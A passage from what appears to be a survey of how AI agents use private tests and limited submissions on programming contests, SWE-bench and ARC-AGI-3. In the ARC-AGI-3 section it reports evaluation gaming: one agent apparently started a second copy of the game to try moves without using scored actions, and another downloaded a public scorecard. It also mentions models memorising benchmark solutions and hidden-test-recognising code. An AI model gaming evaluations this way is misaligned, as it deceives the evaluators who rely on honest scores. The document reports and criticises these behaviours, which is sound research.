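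### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence that selection matters comes from IOI 2025. Samadi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask, then compared several ways to choose 50 submissions per problem. Random selection scored 300.10, and their best method scored 446.75, enough for gold. The candidates and the cap were the same, so the 147-point difference comes entirely from selection.

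The method starts like o1-ioi's, by grouping programs whose outputs agree on 100 model-written inputs. The model then judges programs from two clusters at a time, and clusters rise in the ranking by winning these comparisons. Ranking the clusters by majority vote on their outputs scored only 314.22, because most candidates for hard problems are wrong and so the majority output is often wrong too. The tests were mainly useful for removing duplicates. Adding more tests separated correct programs from wrong ones better, but it also produced more clusters, and the 300 submissions for the whole contest already had to cover 39 subtasks.

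OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the same olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, it had the same 50-submission cap as the 330 students and finished behind only five of them. OpenAI hasn't published how it chose its submissions.

In 2026 Ficek and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, ran a system during the olympiad and scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27. The system had the same time limit and submission cap as the students, but it used up to 760 GPUs, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It submitted ten programs per problem in each of five rounds and used each round's scores to write the next batch. On the IOI 2025 problems, an earlier version of this system improved from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. The same model scored 505 when the evaluator graded 200 independent programs.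 Fifty submissions with feedback therefore scored about as high as 200 without it, although the system wrote more programs in total.

For the last round of the live contest, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them using test inputs and a scoring script written by a model. The final score was 13.7 points above the average of five later runs without this step. But those runs scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the tests may not have improved the score.

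The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, gives less feedback. A team solves a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. Teams rank by problems solved, and ties go to the team with less penalty time, which includes 20 minutes for every wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on its first submission and the last on its ninth, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes to a team's penalty time. A model chose what to submit, without a hand-built selection method like o1-ioi's. NVIDIA's five-round system gained little from extra rounds on these problems, which is consistent with its having no partial scores to learn from.

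### Comparing scores under different caps

An agent that can submit every program it writes only has to write one that works. When a contest caps submissions below that number, the score also measures how well the agent can pick out a working program. The same cap can therefore affect contestants differently. With a cap of ten, for example, a student who writes ten programs for a problem can submit them all, while a system that writes 10,000 has to choose.

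It also matters whether the cap applies to each problem or each subtask. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on IOI 2025, one point above the gold threshold, with up to 50 submission rounds per subtask. The official limit is 50 submissions per problem. If each round ends in a submission, a problem with six subtasks could receive 300 submissions.

| System | Olympiad | Submissions allowed | Score | Gold threshold |
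|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 50 per problem | 213 | about 360 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 per problem | 362.14 | about 360 |
| o3 | 2024 | 50 per problem | 395.64 | about 360 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2025 | 50 rounds per subtask | 439.28 | 438.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b with clustering and a judge | 2025 | 50 per problem | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 system | 2025 | 50 per problem | 533.29 | 438.3 |
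| NVIDIA's 2026 system | 2026 | 50 per problem | 535.4 | 361.12 |

Scores under different caps can still be compared when the higher score came from the system with fewer submissions, because IOI scoring counts only the best result on each subtask and extra submissions never lower a score. o3 with 50 submissions therefore beat o1-ioi with 10,000. By the same reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's 446.75 beats Nemotron-Cascade 2's 439.28, although the two systems also differ in their models and in how many programs they wrote. Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached 507.66 by generating more programs, but that doesn't show it would beat 446.75 under the official cap. Changing the cap can also reverse the order of two systems. NVIDIA's smaller model led its larger one after ten submissions per problem but trailed it after 50.

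Comparing scores from different years takes more care because the problems change. OpenAI's 533.29 came sixth in 2025, and a score two points higher beat every student in 2026.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved ten of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals, eight of them within 100 submissions. Ten is close to OpenAI's 12, but the number of solved problems doesn't show how many submissions each one took. A team that needed 100 submissions for one problem would collect 33 hours of penalties on it in a five-hour contest.

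A generous cap also lets contestants use submissions to learn about the hidden tests. A contestant could add a line that crashes the program if the input has more than 1,000 numbers, and then see whether the evaluator reports a crash or a wrong answer. According to *ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022), the olympiad's scientific committee allows contestants to use such information to debug a general solution, but considers it cheating to write code that recognises individual hidden tests. The criterion in the IOI rules is whether the program would solve significantly fewer tests if the organisers replaced them with equivalent ones, for example from a different random seed. Evaluators could check an AI agent the same way by holding back a second set of equivalent tests and rerunning its final program on them.

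## Bug fixing when the grading tests are hidden

A contest problem states exactly what a program must print. Bug reports are vaguer, so an agent writing tests for a bug fix has to guess more of the expected answers. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python bug fixes mentioned earlier, measures this kind of work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a human-checked set of 500 tasks from an older benchmark. Each task gives the agent a real issue (a bug report or feature request) from the code-sharing site GitHub and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

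Two groups of hidden tests determine whether the patch resolves the issue. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other covers features that already worked and must keep working. The agent submits once and gets no score back. It can run the project's existing tests, but human developers usually added the tests for the bug itself along with their fix, so the agent has to write its own.

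### How often models write tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 recorded runs on these tasks. The agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line and advice to test edge cases, and leaves the rest to it. In 3,000 of the runs, six models each tried all 500 tasks with the normal prompt.

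| Model | Issues resolved | Tasks with a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 tasks but resolved just 13 fewer issues than Claude Opus 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests are useless. GPT-5.2 may also have tested more than the table shows, because the researchers counted only new Python files with test-like names. That count leaves out checks typed into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests.

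Comparisons between runs of the same model are also inconclusive. Agents ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to resolve (6.5 times on average, compared with 4.8 on issues they resolved), probably because harder bugs need more testing.

Most of these files don't test much in the strict sense. Across the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, the files contain 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. An assertion such as `assert total == 100` stops with an error if the total is anything else. A statement such as `print(total)` only shows the number, so the agent must decide whether it is right. A file of prints therefore gives no proxy score. The agent uses it to inspect the program and can easily accept a wrong but plausible number.

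### Asking for tests and forbidding them

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file per task. For Kimi and DeepSeek, they removed the advice about edge cases and told them not to write new test files or scripts. The table compares each model with its own earlier runs on the same 500 tasks. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

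| Model | New instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped writing tests as told | Issues resolved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

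Gemini already wrote tests for most tasks, so its behaviour changed on the fewest. None of the differences in resolved issues is statistically significant, and Gemini's differences in cost aren't either.

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it resolved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. The tests may not have caused these changes, since the researchers ran each prompt only once per task and results vary a lot between runs. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same scaffold five times with GPT-5.4 mini on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The model resolved 58% of the issues at least once but only 24% in all five runs.

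With this much noise, the experiment could easily miss a small benefit. Kimi and DeepSeek together resolved 22 fewer issues in 1,000 attempts. This would fit test files raising the success rate by about two percentage points, but chance could also explain it. For Kimi alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The result for GPT-5.2 is more informative because its interval rules out a gain of more than 2.8 points from the instruction to write tests.

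These effects are tiny compared with the gains from local checking in unfamiliar languages, perhaps because the models know Python well enough to predict what most edits will do. The ban still allowed agents to run existing tests and quick checks on the command line, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, which is only part of the value of testing.

### Systems that act on their own tests

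In Chen and colleagues' runs, an agent could write a test and then ignore it. In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the test results determine what happens next. One agent reads the issue and the code and writes a detailed requirement, which covers how to reproduce the bug, what should happen instead and where to change the code. A second agent uses it to write a patch and ten test scripts. If the patch passes all ten, the system submits it. Otherwise, the system checks the requirement for errors, omissions and ambiguities, rewrites it and tries again, for up to four rounds. If no patch passes every script, it uses the requirement with the best test score.

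After four rounds, only 31% to 56% of these scripts were correct, depending on the model and the benchmark. But when Kuang and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that judged the requirement directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 resolved 34 of 100 Verified issues instead of 46. The average loss across two models and three benchmarks was 7.7 points.

The imperfect tests helped, but most of the benefit may have come from noticing broken patches, which any attempt to run the code would reveal. A patch must be in a valid format before the evaluator can apply it to the code. In the ablation (the comparison with one part of the system removed), an average of 78% of patches applied successfully with the tests and 53% with the judge. Among the patches that applied, 37% resolved the issue with the tests and 40% with the judge. However, the additional patches that applied with the tests could have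 been for harder issues, in which case the tests may also have caught some wrong behaviour.

*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called reSolve on a different kind of work. An agent writes a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular task, and a fresh agent follows it in a clean environment. A separate verifier then writes checks on the result, such as whether a table has the required columns. The verifier sees the task, the skill and the output files, but not the hidden tests or the reference answers. The system keeps the two skills that pass the largest share of their checks and revises them using descriptions of the checks they failed.

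On 86 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, the full reSolve system scored 74.9%. Without the verifier's ranking it scored 66.0%, a drop of 8.9 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). In addition to using its private checks, reSolve queries the hidden grader up to 12 times per task on whether each skill fully passes, and stops when one does.

The 8.9 points may also overstate the value of the ranking. For each task, the full system's final score uses either the new skill or a human-written one, whichever did better in the final trials. This oracle selection raised the number of fully successful trials from 169 to 188 out of 258. The ablated versions may not have had the same advantage. One that followed a single chain of revisions scored 59.4%, below the 60.1% for the human-written skills, which shouldn't happen if it could fall back on the human-written skill whenever that did better.

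### Should the solver and the tester be separate?

A separate tester could reduce error propagation, in which faulty code leads to faulty tests. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the verifier in its own session, without access to the solver's reasoning. reSolve's verifier works similarly, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with one that could see the solver's reasoning. Their ablation therefore supports having checks but provides little evidence about whether to hide that reasoning from the verifier. REAgent still improved even though the same agent writes the patch and the tests from the same document.

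*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing separation. Its test agent sees the issue and the old code but never the patch. If the agent's test fails on the old code, the system freezes the test so the repair agent can't weaken it. A patch that passes goes straight to the hidden evaluator. After a failure, the repair agent can revise the patch up to five times or submit it anyway. The table shows how one repair agent, based on the fairly small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, performs on SWE-bench Verified with tests from different sources.

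| Source of the tests | Issues with a correct test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No separate tests | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training in test writing | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The hidden evaluator's tests for the bug | – | 69.4% |

A correct test here fails on the old code and passes on the human fix. The system can check only the first condition. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) point out in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* that a test may fail on the old code for the wrong reason.

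The drop to 57.3% comes from tests that reject a correct patch, because the repair agent may then change it into a wrong one. False passes can't explain the drop, because when the first patch passes a bad test, the system submits it, as it would have without the test. An agent that can ignore its own tests is partly protected from false rejections, which could be why tests made so little difference in either direction in Chen and colleagues' runs.

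GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same benchmark rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it wrote the tests and fixed the bugs in separate sessions, but the untrained Qwen model lost 3.9 points in the same arrangement. The quality of the tests seems to matter more than who writes them. Even with separate sessions, the tests and the fix can rest on the same misreading of the issue.

The gain for GPT-5.6 Sol also includes the effect of extra computation and up to five more attempts. Measuring the effect of a separate tester alone would require giving the same model the same computation and varying only whether it sees the patch while writing the test. For now, a separate tester is a sensible precaution only for a model that writes good tests.

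### When a correct test covers too little

Guo and colleagues found that even specialised test-writing tools can fail to help. They replaced mini-SWE-agent's own bug-reproducing test with one from each of three such tools in turn. With GPT-5.4 on 100 Verified issues, the agent resolved 71, 71 and 73 with the tools' tests, compared with 74 with its own. The differences are small enough to be noise.

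In one issue, the web framework Django displayed Chinese characters in stored data as escape codes. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page. The generated test was correct but checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

SWE-Doctor writes a test for each behaviour that the issue asks for. It runs the tests in a debugger and gives the repair agent notes on where the fault seems to start and which values the program held. The agent uses the tests as evidence and doesn't have to make them pass. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor raised the share of resolved issues from 73.7% to 75.7% on Verified and from 50.5% to 59.4% on Pro. A test with a wrong expected answer can still lead the agent to the faulty code. On the Pro issues where the generated tests failed even on the human fix, the share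 still rose from 48.4% to 57.6%.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

Tests can't add much to a score that is already close to the maximum. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

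Some of these tests depend on details that no agent could work out from the issue. One imports the function `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Other tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. Even a careful agent can't predict either kind of requirement when it builds a private harness.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If all of them were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The six models in Chen and colleagues' study scored between 60% and 74%, so they had room to improve. Feedback from the real tests also raised the scores of both Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.2 points on Verified. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain why writing test files made so little difference.

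Results on Pro, where scores are lower, are mixed. SWE-Doctor gained more there than on Verified, which would be expected if a ceiling were limiting the Verified scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.7 points on Pro from its separately written tests, compared with 11.8 from the real tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that the problem is coverage, because the median Pro issue has three hidden tests for the requested change, compared with one on Verified, and their test agent concentrates on a single behaviour. SWE-Doctor writes tests for several behaviours, so its larger gain fits this explanation.

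Memorisation may also matter, because a model that remembers the human fix has less need to test its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some Verified tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't specify. Memorisation could help explain how GPT-5.2 does so well while writing so few test files, but Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same signs of memorisation and writes tests for most tasks.

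## ARC-AGI-3: writing a simulator of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The agent's private test harness is a simulator of the game, where it can try moves before making them in the real game.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they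 saw it.

### What an action costs

ARC-AGI-3 has no separate submission. Every action in the real game counts, whether the agent takes it to win or to see what happens, so real actions take the place of the submission budget. Reasoning, running code and practicing in a simulator don't count.

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent with people who were also new to the game. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is:

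(min(1.15, *h*/*a*))²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If that figure is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play on the others.

Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. Suppose people need 20 actions for each level of a five-level game. An agent takes 20, 25, 40 and 20 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 100% and 0%, and the game's score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1) / 15, or 47%. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

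Under these weights, extra actions lower the score less on early levels than on later ones. In a six-level game with the same human figures, an agent loses 4.6 points of the game's score if it takes 100 actions on level 1, and 15.9 points if it takes 30 actions instead of 20 on level 6. An agent is therefore better off experimenting early and bringing a working simulator to the later levels, although those may add new rules.

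### Rodionov's simulator

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built a system around this idea in May 2026. An executable world model is a program that encodes the agent's current theory of its environment. Rodionov used OpenAI's Codex, with a simple controller that sends it the same prompts for every game. The system works in a loop:

1. The game client records each action and the grid that follows it.
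2. The agent writes a Python model of the game. It fills in templates for how actions change the game, how to draw the result as a grid, and how to search for a plan.
3. A supplied program replays all the recorded actions in the model and checks that the model reproduces the recorded grids.
4. The controller asks the agent to simplify the code by replacing special cases with shared rules.
5. The agent searches inside the model for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
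6. A plan executor makes these moves in the real game and compares each new grid with the prediction. At the first mismatch it stops, and the agent revises the model.

The last step limits how many actions the agent wastes when its model is wrong. If the model is wrong about the fourth move of a 20-move plan, the agent wastes at most four actions. The agent can still bypass the executor and play directly, although its prompt instructions are to use the executor as early as possible.

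In the first version of the paper, the agent fully solved 7 of the 25 public games, with a mean RHAE of 32.58%. In the revised version, which replaced these results, the agent solved 8 games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5, with mean scores of 41.29% and 58.12%. Seven of GPT-5.5's ten unsolved games ended early because of technical interruptions such as outages and usage limits, so its average is probably a little low.

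Scores on individual games varied widely. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on the game ft09, while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. On wa30, GPT-5.4 scored 49.77% and GPT-5.5 scored 9.11%. Rodionov attributes such reversals to variation between runs, but each model played each game only once, which is too few runs to tell luck from a difference between the models.

In an early version of the set-up, a GPT-5.4 agent appears to have started a second copy of the real game, where it could try moves without using scored actions. A second copy is a perfect simulator, but using one is evaluation gaming because the agent no longer has to work out the rules. A GPT-5.5 agent appears to have downloaded a public scorecard or similar material for its game. Rodionov discarded these results, cut off general internet access and made the server reject second copies.

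### When a model fits the past but not the next move

Suppose a key has moved a red square one cell to the right from each of columns 3, 4 and 5. One program stores these three moves in a table, and another adds one to the column number. Both pass the replay check, but the table can't predict the move from column 6. Simplifying the code favours the second program, because only the table grows with each new observation.

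The principle of minimum description length makes this preference precise. The best theory is the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using it. Rodionov's system relies on the agent to follow repeated requests for simpler code and doesn't calculate these lengths.

The simplest program that fits the record may still have the wrong rules. Suppose there is a grey block in column 8 that the square hasn't touched. The block might stop the square, or the square might push it. Both rules fit the record and take about a line of code. A program with no rule for blocks is shorter still, and in that program the square passes through the block. The agent can only find out which is right by moving the square into the block, which is worth doing on level 1, where extra actions matter less.

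Completing a level doesn't prove that a theory is right either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7, playing without a simulator, completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions. It acted on the theory that clicking teleported the active character. The theory was wrong but happened to work on that level. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

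Planning with a simulator can also produce plans that rely on the simulator's errors. If the simulator lets the square pass through blocks, the shortest plan may well go through one. Such an error is systematic, so searching longer makes the agent more likely to find a plan that depends on it.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from firing. At the lowest level of randomness they tested, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, which made these tricks less reliable. At their best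 setting, the agent's average survival fell to 918 time steps in the imitation but rose to 1,092 in the real game.

Rodionov's executor catches this kind of error at the first wrong prediction, but it can't make the agent question its whole theory, so the agent may keep patching a bad model instead of looking for another. In one later run, an agent used 1,008 actions on a level that people complete in 61, which scores 0.4% for the level. Rodionov excluded this run from the results because a server restart had interrupted its batch.

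### Is the simulator worth the effort?

A July follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of the agent to separate the effects of the system's parts. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator, in any form. The third also received the requests to simplify. The full version added replay checking, fixed templates, and programs for finding mismatches. The table shows the mean RHAE on the public games, with one run per game.

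| Model and reasoning setting | Text only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The score fell in three of the four settings when a simulator was required but not checked. Writing one takes effort, and planning with a wrong one wastes actions. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not have had a stable model to simplify.

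The full version came first in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, that would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. Some of the margins mean little, because one very bad game can lower an average by almost four points. The result also doesn't show the effect of the replay check alone, since the templates and the mismatch programs came with it.

Exact checking can also encourage overfitting. The templates let the agent override how the model draws particular details, so it could make a replay match without understanding the rule behind those details. The checker reports each override as a warning, and the prompt calls overrides modelling debt. Evaluators could count these warnings to see how much of a perfect replay score came from overrides.

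Switching to a better model raised scores more than adding a simulator did. With text only, moving from GPT-5.4 high to GPT-5.5 xhigh added 38 points. The full system added 2 to 13 points over text only and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

The gap was small for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.8% with the full system and 96.0% with text only. Both versions completed all 183 public levels. The full system took 7,758 actions and the text-only version 10,111, compared with a human total of 17,135. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data.

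The text version could still run Python and write short scripts, so the comparison measures the value of requiring an agent to maintain a simulator, not the value of simulation itself. Capable agents may build the tools they need without being required to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one test in which the model could run code. For a maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a navigation program, then added combat rules and a model of moving patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game, the same kind of check that Rodionov's system supplied.

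### From below 1% to nearly 100%

Scores on the 25 public games are not directly comparable to scores on the 110 hidden games, which are harder. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games, which it calls semi-private, to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for its yearly competition. Its official leaderboard includes only hidden-game scores, which originally came from a minimal scaffold that gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. Its separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists custom scaffolds with self-reported scores on the public games.

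At launch, the best model scored 0.50% on the hidden games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 has a verified score of 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Scores on the public games rose sooner. The community leaderboard lists Rodionov's system at 99.0% on 15 July and Tycho, which can also build and test an executable model, at 100.0% on 29 July. In August NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for its AVO agent system with Claude Opus 5. AVO interacts with the game directly instead of being built around an explicit simulator, so an agent can get a perfect public score without one.

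| Month in 2026 | System | Games | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden | Minimal | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Hidden | Minimal | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | Minimal | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | Minimal | 30.2% |
| July | Rodionov's system with GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Custom scaffold | 99.0% |
| July | Tycho | Public | Custom scaffold | 100.0% |
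| August | AVO with Claude Opus 5 | Public | Custom scaffold | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Minimal | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | Provider's memory features | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden | Minimal | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Minimal | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | Provider's memory features | 100% |

The memory features keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. With them, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The minimal scaffold keeps only the notes that the model selects, so the model may have to work out parts of the game again.

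### Which scores should count?

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model copes with a task that nobody prepared it for, but a custom scaffold can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. As an extreme example, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In early tests, the foundation also found that the benefits of scaffolds varied between games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers at Duke University had built while working on three other games. On a different game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

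The other side argues that people use models with tools and memory, so testing models without them underestimates what they can do. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* takes this view. Its scaffold gave Claude Opus 5 ordinary file and command-line tools, and the agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the model's official 30.16%, and NVIDIA makes a similar comparison for AVO. Both compare scaffolded scores on public games with official scores on hidden games, so they overstate how much the scaffolds helped.

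OpenAI raised a narrower objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), where it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the same kind of memory features that Astra later used. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3%, compared with an official 7.8%. That would be almost a fivefold increase. Tripling fits much better with a starting score of 13.33%, which the model got on the public games. If 38.3% is also a public-game score, it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from hidden games.

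Chollet replied that scaffolds built for the benchmark, or with knowledge of its format, shouldn't count, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results both with and without the providers' memory features. This seems right, because the results without them allow comparisons between models under the same conditions, while the results with them show what a model can do when it keeps its reasoning between moves. Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence of general ability than a perfect score on the public games, because it comes from hidden games.

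Selective reruns also raise some public scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a system that writes each game as a program and plans inside it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. When a game scored below 80%, they ran it again with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. If a game is equally likely to score 60% or 100% on any run, a single run averages 80%, but rerunning after each 60% and keeping the better score averages 90% without any improvement in the system. Rodionov avoided this in the July study by rerunning all 25 games if a technical failure ruined any one of them.

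The 2026 competition is better evidence about custom scaffolds because it scores them on hidden games. Entries run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs, a research group, won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56 on the leaderboard open during the contest. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, so it's unclear how much this testing contributed.

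Competitors use the public games as their own test harness for the hidden ones. ARC Prize noted when it announced the mid-year prizes that an entrant who came third in June had warned that local checks on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard. The entrant's scaffold could propose several actions and choose between them, but its best run had all of these features switched off.

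## Learning a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow exact rules, so a simulator's predictions can be checked exactly against the next grid. A judge's taste is harder to learn, because the same instructions can produce a good poem one time and a weak one the next. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) at Fulcrum Research had agents learn such a taste from scores alone.

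In each task, the agent writes a prompt with guidelines for writing poems. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows the guidelines to write poems on a set of training topics. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores each poem against a rubric (a list of features that earn marks) that the agent never sees. Each scored poem uses up one label. The agent chooses how many poems to have scored in each batch, revises the prompt after reading the scores, and chooses when to submit a final version. The judge then scores poems that Haiku writes from the final prompt on new topics.

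The label budget, which went up to 10,000, is a kind of submission budget, but a poem has no answer key that an agent could reconstruct from repeated scores. The researchers based five rubrics on poets' styles and ran each agent three times per rubric, so an agent's average at a given budget comes from 15 runs. The four agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The rubrics add up marks for separate features and give partial credit. Suppose a rubric gives two marks for sentences that run over several lines. If the agent asks for such sentences and Haiku writes them in half of the poems, the average rises by one mark, even if the agent has guessed no other feature. With a pass-or-fail judge, the agent would learn nothing until it had found every feature.

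### The normalised score

The five judges differ in difficulty and in the range of scores they give. To average over them, Girit and colleagues measured two reference points for each judge: the mean score of a prompt written without guidance (the blind mean) and that of a prompt written with the rubric in view (the rubric-visible mean). If *S* is the agent's mean score, its normalised score is:

(*S* − blind mean) / (rubric-visible mean − blind mean)

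If the blind mean is 3, the rubric-visible mean is 7 and the agent's prompt scores 6, the normalised score is 3/4, or 75%. A prompt that does worse than the blind one gets a negative score, as some of GPT-5.5's early prompts did. The score can also exceed 100%, because the agent may find wording that works better on Haiku than a prompt based on the rubric.

### Fable 5 and the Milton judge

The hardest of the five judges had a rubric based on the poet John Milton. In one run with a budget of 1,000 labels, Fable 5 called the judge 36 times.

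| Phase | Calls | Labels used | Range of batch means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style screen | 1–5 | 42 | 3.0–4.1 |
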